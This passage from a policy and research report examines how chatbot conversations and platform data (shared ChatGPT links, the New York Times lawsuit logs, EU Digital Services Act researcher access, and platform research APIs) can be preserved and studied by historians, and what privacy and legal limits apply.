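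| Data donation | Typically hundreds or thousands of people | Volunteers who download and send their history | People with sensitive histories refuse or remove parts |
| Browser panels | Agarwal and Sen's experiment, with 1,065 people | Paid participants using Chrome on a computer | Phone use is missing, and people know they are being recorded |
| Publicly shared chats | More than 130,000 conversations on archive.org | People who created a public link | Unusually funny, useful or shocking answers |

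### The shared conversations on archive.org

Many chatbots have a "share" button that puts a copy of a conversation on a web page with its own address. Anyone who has the link can usually open the page, and if somebody posts the link publicly or submits it to the Wayback Machine, a crawler can save the page like any other.

In the summer of 2025, journalists found that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google's search results. Users could tick an option to let search engines find a chat they shared, and some had apparently done so without understanding it. OpenAI withdrew the option at the end of July, calling it a short-lived experiment, and worked to remove the conversations from search results.

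Removing a page from Google does not remove an archived copy. 404 Media reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 conversations on archive.org, including some with Claude and Grok. In August, Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told the investigative researcher Henk van Ess that the Internet Archive would probably agree to exclude the shared ChatGPT pages if OpenAI asked, but that OpenAI had not asked. The Archive could hide the pages and still keep the files, as with excluded news sites.

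Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the 130,000 conversations by subject. 404 Media also examined a separate collection of nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. Some users had evidently confided in the chatbot or sought legal help from it, as the conversations included apparent non-disclosure agreements, details of contracts and questions about relationships.

For historians, pages of shared chatbot conversations have an advantage over most screenshots because they come from the company's own server and often contain the whole conversation. They can show that a chatbot gave a particular answer to a real person, but they are poor evidence of how common the answer was, because people tend to share what surprises them. A person who meant to show a conversation to one colleague also did not agree to put it in a permanent public collection.

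### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 led to the largest known sets of chatbot conversations that a company has had to preserve or hand over. The Times and other publishers with similar cases wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had copied their articles or used them to answer questions.

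On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop erasing its logs of users' conversations, even those that users had deleted, and to store separately any that it would normally have erased. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use through the API, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or business customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data.

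OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The order gives no date when OpenAI may delete the data it must keep. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the data covered April to September of that year, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that the team could use it only to meet legal obligations.

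Even if historians could read them, these logs would over-represent what people wanted to get rid of, because they consist of conversations OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. Under a more promising exception in the same order, OpenAI agreed to keep saving logs from accounts associated with 89 web domains, wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to be news sites, judging by names such as irelandtopnews.com and breakinglatest.news. If those sites used ChatGPT to write articles, the logs could show what their editors asked for, which nobody can work out from the published pages.

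OpenAI also had to give the publishers a different set of 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) notes that Wang had considered the privacy risk acceptable because OpenAI would anonymise the logs and a protective order restricted their use.

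The publishers' lawyers and experts can study the sample, but the public cannot. OpenAI says access controls are meant to stop The Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. These date from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

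### Why evidence for a lawsuit is not an archive

The 20 million conversations cover most or all of the 2024 US presidential campaign. If only 0.5% of them concerned elections, that would be 100,000 conversations, enough to study how voters worded their questions and how the answers changed over the year. But the lawyers needed to know about copying, so their experts looked for that. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT gave people accurate news in its own words.

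The publishers also dispute how representative the sample is. In a July motion for sanctions, they alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations since the lawsuit began and had compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. Those conversations probably matter most for the history of news. OpenAI rejected the accusations on 14 August, telling the court that the motion mischaracterised events and routine legal practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

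No ruling on the July motion appears to have been published. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the judge could settle without a trial the larger question of whether OpenAI infringed copyright.

When the case ends, OpenAI will have little reason to keep the logs, and parties commonly have to return or destroy confidential evidence. An archive, by contrast, has a duty to keep its collection, a catalogue of its contents, and rules that eventually let people read them. If historians want any of these conversations to survive, somebody would have to ask the court before the case ends and explain why people whose chats ended up in a copyright dispute should become subjects of historical research.

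### Deletion rights and the archiving exemption

People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their political doubts, often believing they can delete the conversation later. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent.

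In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. Article 17 makes an exception for archiving in the public interest and for historical research, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Article 89 requires archives to keep no more personal data than they need, and to remove or replace names where they can do their work without them.

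The exception is narrow. The regulation's introductory text describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal obligation to acquire and preserve records of lasting value and to provide access to them. A national archive fits that description, but a chatbot company that keeps its old logs probably does not. Data about political opinions and health also receives extra protection, so an archive would need a specific basis in EU or national law to hold most of these conversations. The exception permits archiving but does not oblige OpenAI or Google to give an archive anything.

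Because of this difference in law, OpenAI must for now keep the deleted American conversations from mid-2025 that the American court order covered, but it no longer has to keep most of the European ones. This gives European users back control of their data but will leave European historians with fewer records.

### Names are not the only way to identify someone

Removing a user's name from a chat does not make it anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each person's name. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. OpenAI raised the same danger when it objected to handing over the 20 million conversations, and cited the law professor Paul Ohm's article on "the surprising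 failure of anonymization" (OpenAI, 2025).

Chat histories pose a greater privacy risk than search histories because people write at length and explain their circumstances. A local official who asks for help with a speech may reveal their identity without giving their name. Users also write about relatives, colleagues and patients, and the user's consent does not cover these people.

Heavier redaction can make the records less useful. OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and the company supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Automatic redaction could also remove the words political historians most need. If a program deletes all personal names, the question "Did Biden win Georgia?" no longer shows which candidate the user asked about. A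 better program would keep the names of public figures, but it would have to distinguish the former president from a private person named Biden.

### Statistics, secure rooms and long delays

Publishing only totals, as OpenAI does with Signals, is the safest of the proposed methods. A company could report each month how many people in each country asked about elections, vaccines or a war, and leave out any group with fewer than, say, 100 people. It could also add a small random number to every total, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person's chats were included. An error of 20 hardly matters in a total of 50,000, but it would make a total of 15 useless. This method suits policymakers, who need timely evidence about common behaviour. However, it cannot preserve the wording of the AI's answers, and somebody has to choose the categories in advance.

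A secure room would let researchers work with the conversations themselves. They would run their programs on computers that cannot send data out, and staff would check the results before anyone took them away. Statistical offices already handle confidential census and tax records this way. A researcher could test a new idea years later, or read a few hundred conversations to see whether the software had labelled them correctly.

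The Times case shows why a company under study should not host the inspection of its own data. OpenAI had the publishers' experts inspect its training data on its own computers. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that engineers erased their experts' programs and search results in November 2024. OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss and only needed to run the searches again. Whoever was right, historians should not have to depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating, and a national library or statistical office would be a more neutral host.

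The third proposal is to seal the conversations for decades. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, and opened the 1950 returns in 2022. Under the same rule, chats from 2025 would become public in 2097, when a user who was 20 in 2025 would be 92. Most adult users would have died by then, and the EU's data protection regulation does not cover the dead. But the conversations can also embarrass or endanger users' children, and thieves and governments would have 72 years to get at a collection that users were promised nobody would read. The sealed conversations would also be useless to anyone writing election rules in the 2020s.

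A sealed collection would be easier to defend if it were small and the people whose conversations it held had agreed to it. A company could invite a random selection of users to deposit some of their conversations with a national library, let them withdraw until the deposit closed, and destroy the rest on the usual schedule. Storage would cost almost nothing, since a million conversations of ten kilobytes each come to ten gigabytes. People who agreed would still differ from those who refused, but the company could help correct for this by publishing totals by subject for all users, to show researchers which subjects the volunteers had left out.

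## What platform data does European law open to researchers?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) lets them ask the company for data that is publicly accessible on its service, such as posts. Article 40(4) lets them apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as records of which posts the service recommended to whom. Applications for internal data opened at the end of October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved one.

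Both rights apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large. There are now 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. They include Google Search, TikTok, X and, since August 2026, ChatGPT.

### Who qualifies and what they can study

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that researchers at non-profit organisations, as well as those at universities, can request public data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and ask only for what they need. The company must respond without undue delay and, if technically possible, provide the data in real time. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a content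 library and an API of public posts as examples of how a company might provide it.

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, decides on many of the applications for internal data because most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland. In autumn 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*.

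Applicants for internal data must become vetted researchers, who can be based outside the EU. Besides meeting the same conditions as other applicants, they must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The Act takes its definition of a research organisation from an EU copyright directive, which includes universities and their libraries but treats other public libraries and archives separately, as cultural heritage institutions. A national library that wanted TikTok's data for its collections would therefore probably need to partner with a university.

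All the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, meaning widespread harm that a very large service could cause. The Act lists the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights (including freedom of information), and harm to elections, public debate, public security, public health, children or people's well-being. Researchers can also use internal data to test whether a company's measures against these risks work. A study of one false AI Overview about a boxing match would not qualify, but a study of a pattern of false answers about voting probably would. A historian who only wanted to document what people saw in 2026 would have no right to the data unless the project addressed one of these risks.

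### A request about AI-made videos in a feed

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know whether TikTok's recommendation feed favoured AI-made videos about an election over other videos on the same subject. Anyone can see how many views a public video has, but not how many of those views came from the feed, who the viewers were or why the feed chose the video. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for requesting data, gives examples of internal data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure to content, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on some users and compares them with others.

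The team applies through an online portal that the Commission runs. TikTok must publish a catalogue of its data to help applicants, but the catalogue need not be complete, and the team can request data outside it. The team must show that each item it requests is necessary and proportionate. It might request daily views of each election video over the eight weeks before the vote, broken down by region and age group, instead of every user's viewing history. It would also need a sample of unlabelled videos, because TikTok labelled only about a third of the AI-made files in Indicator's March 2026 test.

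If the request includes personal data, the team must state its legal basis for using them and show that it has assessed the risks. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán advises applicants to consult their organisation's data protection officer before they start. It also expects them to check first whether public data would be enough.

The team can apply to the German regulator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. Because it expects many applications, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply through their own regulator first. If the team did so, the German regulator would write an initial assessment and forward the file, but the Irish regulator would decide.

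If Coimisiún na Meán approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which states what data the company must provide, how, and between which dates. It also publishes a summary on the portal. Irish law then obliges the company to give access, under a provision in the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

TikTok can ask the regulator for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article with these rules. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions of access. If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own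 expense, but the regulator can decline.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons and a new date |
| The company asks for changes | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The regulator and the company agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
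| The mediation ends | 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, the team would wait about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. A company that believes the researcher is entitled to no data may also have to appeal under the Broadcasting Act soon after the reasoned request arrives, according to an article on Mondaq by Irish lawyers.

The regulator decides how the team will work with the data. TikTok might send a copy, or the team might have to use a secure processing environment, a computer system that lets researchers analyse data without taking them away. Whoever operates the system, whether TikTok or another organisation, must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project. The New York Times case suggests that an independent operator would be safer.

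TikTok must also supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain each field, and changelogs, which list changes to the system. Without a changelog, the team could mistake a new way of counting views for a change in what people watched.

Suppose the data show that AI-made videos were 2% of the election videos but received 6% of the views that came from the feed. On average, each AI-made video received about 3.1 times as many of these views as an election video not made by AI. This would be far better evidence of exposure than a web archive could provide, but it would not prove that the feed favoured videos because they were AI-made. Viewers might have watched those videos for longer, and the feed might promote any video that holds attention. To separate these explanations, the team would need the ranking data or an A/B test in which TikTok had changed how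 the feed treats AI-made videos. It would then have to publish its findings without exposing individual users.

### Applications so far

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main subjects, though the Commission did not say how many applications concerned them. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access.

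On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, spoke at a conference on search engines in Hamburg. According to notes by the media researcher Axel Bruns, regulators had still not approved any application for internal data (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). By then, the 80 working days had run out even for applications submitted on 19 May, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval. Since then, neither the Commission nor Coimisiún na Meán appears to have announced an approval, a delivery of data or a new count.

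*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) seems to contradict this. It stated on 4 September that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for an approval, because AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports only that the group applied in the week the rules took effect.

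AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview. Google's figures could supply the search-by-search evidence that the Wikipedia traffic study lacked. The group also wanted to examine a risk to media freedom. In September 2025 it had easily found Overviews on German politics, several of which wrongly named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. By late October such Overviews had become rarer. AlgorithmWatch did not know whether Google had changed the product because of a complaint the group and its allies had made that month or for another reason. Internal changelogs might show why.

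The best-documented refusal is of a request for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably provide, and for internal data on reported content, shares outside the platform and how TikTok enforced its rules.

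Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026. The team had met only two of seven requirements, apparently those on disclosing its funding and on studying a systemic risk. Although the team had applied through the Dutch regulator, Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English and Irish. The team's documents were in another language, so it failed to prove that its members worked at universities. It also failed the requirements on commercial independence, data security, the amount of data and the period it covered, and the plan for publishing results without harming users' privacy.

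Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone cannot explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published much guidance and for treating the application like a research grant proposal. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that data about Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities" need strict protection. That is a fair argument for secure access, but it does not explain why the regulators could not ask for a translated employment document early in a 16-week review.

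AlgorithmWatch's main criticism is the delay. It first applied on 17 February 2024, for data on chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the procedure took another 20 months to come into force. Weller called the companies' data catalogues superficial, so applicants have to guess what data exist. She also noted that companies had described their data as too sensitive for researchers while selling data to customers.

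Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each. This is a particular problem for research on AI-made content, because the same fake video may appear on TikTok, Instagram and X within an hour. If one regulator refuses or one company seeks mediation, the researchers may be able to trace only part of the video's spread.

The regulators reply that the system is new and improving. The Commission official told MLex, the news service that published Brandstätter's report, that guidance and help from other researchers were making applications better. National regulators are preparing further guidance together, and the Commission brought them together with the companies in May. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers before the system opened and publishes a monthly newsletter about it. These steps should help future applicants avoid some of the mistakes in the Dutch application.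 They will do less to relieve the staff shortage, since so many decisions fall to one national authority.

### Enforcement of access to public data

The Commission has so far taken action over access to public data, not over vetted access. Its proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok include suspected failures to give researchers the access that Article 40(12) requires.

In July 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access to its public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fine also covered X's blue ticks and its ad library.

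AliExpress, a shopping site, avoided such a decision on this point by making commitments, including on researchers' access to public data. The Commission made these commitments binding in June 2025. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach, because their procedures and tools could leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. These findings are not final rulings, and the companies can contest them. When the Commission summarised its enforcement in May 2026, it reported outcomes only for AliExpress and X.

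These cases may improve access for future researchers, but they do not settle individual disputes. When a request fails, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency advises the applicant to report it to a regulator or the Commission, which then looks for a pattern of violations. A fine also cannot restore posts that people deleted while researchers had no access. French librarians have been unable to collect from X since June 2023, two and a half years before the fine.

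Researchers also disagree with companies about what counts as public. Weller said that platforms interpret the term differently and vary in how they respond to applications. When a company calls data private, researchers have to use the much slower procedure for internal data.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive this status in its own right. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine put monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

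The Act has no category for AI chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and lawyers debated whether this definition could cover a service that writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it should, because legal classification should depend on what a service does for its users. The Commission took a similar view in its decision.

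Even before this decision, the Act could cover AI answers inside other designated services. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into such a service. AI Overviews and AI Mode are parts of Google Search, so researchers can presumably request data about them. Google blamed a "technical gap" for AI Mode's answers about the 2020 election, and a European researcher might ask when the gap began and how many people in the EU it affected. The researcher would need to connect this American episode to a risk in Europe, and Google's figures for American users might remain unavailable.

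From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to elections, media pluralism and fundamental rights, and pay for independent audits. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data on, for example, which news sites ChatGPT cited and how often. If they gained access to conversations in a secure environment, they could also count questions about voting, a category that OpenAI's 2025 usage study did not have. To get that access, they would have to convince the regulator that totals would not be enough.

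It is less clear what counts as publicly accessible data on ChatGPT. Conversations shared through a public link are the obvious case. Most answers are visible only to the person who asked, so a researcher probably could not use Article 40(12) to obtain them from OpenAI. The provision might help researchers audit ChatGPT with programs that put test questions to it and save the replies, if the Commission applied its reasoning about scraping on X to such programs. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on this.

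It is also unclear whether the law covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. ChatGPT will probably search if a voter asks who is ahead in the polls, but it may rely on its training if the voter asks how proportional representation works. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and they argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI might argue that answers without a search are outside the law. If it won, the data open to researchers could shrink or grow whenever the company changed how often the model searches, even if people's questions stayed the same.

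### What happens to the data afterwards

Article 40 gives researchers access only to data that a company still has. The delegated act does not require the company to keep data when someone applies for it, and regulators must consider a company's objection that the data do not exist. Suppose a platform routinely deletes detailed recommendation logs after 90 days. If a team applied on election day and the regulator took the full 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, the logs from the campaign would be gone by the time the request reached the company.

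The Commission can order a company to keep documents while it monitors compliance with the Act. It sent TikTok such an order in December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, and in January 2026 it told X to keep internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. These orders are probably the Act's strongest tool for preventing the loss of evidence, but they serve the Commission's investigations. They do not give historians a right to read the documents or require anyone to transfer them to an archive.

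A team's access rights last only as long as its project. The reasoned request includes an end date for access, and when the regulator sets the conditions, it considers how long the team plans to store the data and how it plans to destroy them. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, adds that researchers may lose access at any time if they break the terms.

The delegated act sets no general deadline for teams to destroy their data. It also prohibits companies from imposing their own rules on archiving, storage or deletion if these could hinder the research, unless the regulator has included them in the reasoned request. This protects teams from having to delete posts from their datasets whenever users delete them on the platform, a common condition of API access. EU data protection law also lets researchers keep personal data for longer than companies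 usually can, if they protect the people the data is about.

How much survives will therefore depend heavily on which form of access the regulator chooses. A team given a copy on its university's computers could keep the data until the approved storage period ends, but a team working in a secure environment would be left with only its notes and the results it was allowed to take out. Article 40 would not require the operator to preserve the dataset for later scholars.

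Reuse is difficult in either case, because the regulator approves named researchers for a specific project. Another historian who doubted the German team's conclusion about TikTok could not simply ask the team for its files. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid teams from sharing data with anyone else, including peer reviewers. A second team could apply for the same data, but the company might have deleted them or changed how it records views, which would make the published finding impossible to check.

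The delegated act has no procedure for depositing data in a library or archive. Researchers could propose a deposit in their application, naming a national archive, setting a date to review whether to open the files, and offering to remove personal details that later readers would not need. The regulator would have to decide whether the deposit was still necessary for research on a systemic risk, and the archive would need its own legal basis for holding personal data. Nobody appears to have tried this. Codebooks, changelogs and tables of totals would be easier to deposit, unless the company's confidentiality claims covered them, and would still let later readers see how the feed changed.

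The Act also creates some public records that do not depend on a vetted researcher. The portal must publish a summary of every reasoned request, which would at least show historians what kinds of data a company held. The Commission also runs a database in which platforms record their reasons for removing or restricting content. Entries are searchable for six months and remain in downloadable daily files after that, according to the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024). An entry can show when and why a platform acted, but it does not include the post itself, so a historian studying the removal of a deepfake would need to get the video elsewhere.

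## What can researchers obtain outside the European regime?

Researchers who study elections or news outside the EU generally have no legal right to platform data. They can apply for tools that companies offer on their own terms, pay for data, or collect public posts without permission and accept some legal risk. A team in Nairobi or Ottawa could use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act only to study risks in the EU, so the team could seldom use it to study its own country's politics.

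### How access narrowed

Until 2023, Twitter (now X) was the easiest large platform to study. Its free academic API gave researchers about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access. Prices for large volumes of data started at $42,000 a month, which Nieman Lab noted no student could afford. ChatGPT had been released three months before the announcement, so researchers lost their best source of public conversation just as AI-generated text was becoming common.

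The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, surveyed 167 researchers about Twitter's new rules. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* reports that they cancelled or halted over 100 projects, or moved them to other platforms. About half of the researchers were also more worried about being sued. Notes on a 2024 talk on Axel Bruns's blog, snurb.info, apparently describe the same survey and say about 60% of projects were affected. The survey was aimed at researchers affected by the changes, so that percentage can't be applied to all Twitter research.

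*RIP Twitter API* identified 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year grew by roughly 25% annually through 2022, stagnated in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. This timing fits the loss of the API, especially as studies often take a year or more to publish, though some researchers may have left because the platform's users were leaving.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, its main research tool, on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The tool had let researchers and journalists search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which ones were spreading fastest. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle mostly lacked. But Meta limits the library to academic and non-profit researchers, so most commercial newsrooms lost access.

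### What the platforms offer now

| Tool | Who can use it | What it covers | Posts that users delete | Taking data away | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Content Library | Approved academic and non-profit researchers | Public posts, except from very small accounts | Researchers must delete their copies | Analysis in a secure environment, with checks on what leaves it | Missing in a 2025 test |
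| TikTok Research API | Approved non-profit researchers, mainly in the US and Europe | Public videos by adults, except those from Canada | Researchers must delete their copies | Universities can download data; others work in TikTok's own environment | Missing in a 2025 test |
| YouTube Researcher Program | Approved academics | Details of public videos, channels and comments, but not the video files | General API rules require users to refresh or delete stored data after 30 days | Yes, through the API | The API has a field for altered or synthetic content, but outsiders may not be able to read it |
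| X API | Anyone who pays | Public posts | Users of the API must delete their copies | Yes, with strict limits on sharing | Unclear |
| Reddit's research programme | Approved academics | Public posts and comments | Researchers must delete their copies | Yes, with limits on sharing | Some forums add their own tags |

For historians, the duty to delete is the worst of these restrictions. Meta periodically sends researchers lists of posts that are no longer available. Researchers must erase their copies and certify the deletion, or lose access. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and remove whatever has disappeared from the API. A library could not use either tool to build a permanent collection of deleted AI-made videos, even widely watched ones.

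These tools also miss material that disappears quickly. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video to its API, and Meta can take up to four days to add a new account. If a campaign volunteer posts a fake recording of a candidate and TikTok removes it the next morning, the video may never enter the research data. Neither company's tool includes live streams, and Meta's also omits Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after a day.

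### How complete are the data?

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared the posts that two test accounts saw with what Meta's and TikTok's tools returned. One account browsed Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election. The other browsed TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both accounts favoured political content. Bekavac and Mayer used software that saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, over 4,000 posts in all. They report that researchers could obtain about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts through these tools.

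The Instagram figure is now out of date. It is based on an old rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49.35% of the posts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024, which would have excluded 11.45% of the same posts, and to 100 a year later, which would have excluded 2.47%. Researchers still may not be able to get all of the other 97.5%, because some users will have deleted their posts or made their accounts private.

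Deletion probably explains most of the TikTok gap. On 4 March 2025, only 76.7% of the videos were still online, close to the 75% that researchers could obtain. Only 53.6% of the political videos remained, compared with 79.2% of the others. At each of three checks, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing videos had already passed 100,000 plays. One account's feed is not enough to establish how often political videos disappear from TikTok as a whole, but a difference this large is a good reason to save election videos on the day they appear.

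The tools also return fewer details about each post than the platform sends to an ordinary browser. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields in the browser, 100 in the Content Library's API and 14 on its search page. Many of the missing fields may be useless to researchers, but the names of some suggest they record whether Instagram had detected AI-generated content or made a post harder to share. Without those fields, researchers cannot use the tool to study how consistently Instagram labels AI-made images.

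*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test for faults in the API itself. The researchers requested data on about 260,000 videos from viewing histories donated by volunteers, and the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. By visiting the videos' pages, the researchers found that about 36% of these were no longer public. They recovered data for another 18% by repeating the requests in different ways. That left about 32,000 public videos, one in eight of the original sample, for which TikTok provided no data.

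Some of the missing videos were from Canada, which TikTok's documentation says the API excludes. Others were advertisements. The API also omitted videos that TikTok had posted itself, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the bill to ban the app in the United States. The researchers found no reason for many of the other omissions. In a second test, they sampled ten videos from each of 339 creators whose videos had appeared in the German feed. They could retrieve all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for five, including the British newspaper The Sun.

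The researchers also found that one deleted video in a batch of 100 could make the API omit public videos in that batch. Requesting each video separately avoids this problem, but the API allows only 1,000 requests a day. Bekavac and Mayer's test accounts received 200–300 posts in about an hour a day. At 250 videos per person, a team could look up the feeds of 400 volunteers each day in batches of 100, but only four volunteers' feeds if it requested one video at a time.

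Meta's limits are a bigger problem for anyone studying discussions. Meta allows researchers to collect 500,000 comments a week. The most popular post in the Instagram and TikTok sample had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect at that rate.

### Can researchers collect public posts without permission?

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues could tell that TikTok's data were incomplete only because they had scraped the site. In the United States, someone who scrapes without permission may face claims under contract, computer misuse and copyright law.

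Contract claims rest on a platform's terms of service, which commonly forbid scraping. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech and false information. X said the reports had driven away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the judge found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its criticism and could not use a ban on scraping to avoid the high standard of proof for defamation.

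X appealed. EFF (2024) and other civil liberties groups told the appeals court that California law does not let a company enforce contract terms that discourage speech on matters of public interest. X called its suit a "vanilla" contract claim for economic losses in a reply to CCDH, quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges seemed to doubt X's case at a hearing around the end of September 2026. They do not appear to have ruled yet. If X won, a platform could try to recover lost advertising revenue from researchers even when their findings were true.

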